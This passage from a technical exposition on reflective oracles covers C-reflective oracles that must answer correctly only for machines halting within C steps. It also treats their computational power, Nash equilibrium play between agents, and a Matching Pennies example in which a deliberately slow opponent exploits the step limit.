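Another approach is to require the oracle to be right only about machines that run in polynomial time and can use that oracle. Such an oracle must still be right about the results of much longer computations. For any ordinary program A, there is a machine that takes a number n and simulates A for n steps. If A halts, the machine returns A's output. Otherwise, it queries the oracle for what the same machine would return on 2ⁿ, and returns the answer. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so every run in this chain is fast. Starting from n = 10, the simulations last 10 steps, then 1,024, then about 10³⁰⁸. If A ever halts, some run in the chain will find its output, and the oracle must pass it back correctly to the earlier runs.

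No computable oracle can do this, for the same reason that no reflective oracle is computable.

The solution is to give the whole chain one fixed limit. For a number C, a *C-reflective oracle* must be right about every machine that uses the same oracle and halts within C steps, but it may give any answer about slower machines. Such an oracle exists and is computable. If we cut off every machine after C steps, the set of queries the machines can write is finite, closed and bounded, so Theorem 5.1 applies.

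C can grow with the input. Let f(n) be its value for inputs of length n. There is a constant c such that any problem a program can solve using f(n) units of memory can also be solved in c·f(n) steps with a c·f(n)-reflective oracle, even if the original program takes exponentially many steps. Each machine simulates a fixed number of the program's steps, then queries the oracle about a machine that continues from the resulting memory state. The last machine returns the program's answer without using the oracle, so the oracle's answer about that machine must be correct. Its answer about the machine before that must then be correct too, and so on back to the first.

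A single query is enough to decide whether a problem has a solution if a program can check any candidate solution in f(n) steps. The query asks whether a machine that draws a candidate at random and checks it succeeds with probability above a threshold, which is set between zero and the chance of drawing any particular candidate. The memory result also implies that the oracle can solve these problems, because a program can try the candidates one after another in the same memory, but the single query avoids the long chain. Both results give only lower bounds on what these oracles can compute.

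Agents with a C-reflective oracle still play an exact Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game if every player's comparison machine halts within C steps. The theorems about learning over unlimited time do not carry over to a fixed C, because the history eventually becomes too long to read in C steps. A time-limited version of AIXI that can reason about its equals seems possible, but nobody appears to have worked it out in detail.

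Even in a one-shot game, a slow opponent can prevent equilibrium play. In Matching Pennies, suppose the opponent's program wastes C steps before it calls the oracle. The matching player's comparison machine has to run that program, so it exceeds the limit and the oracle may give any answer about it, such as always answering heads. The opponent's comparison machine only has to run the matching player's short program, so the oracle must still answer correctly about it, and the opponent plays tails and wins every time.
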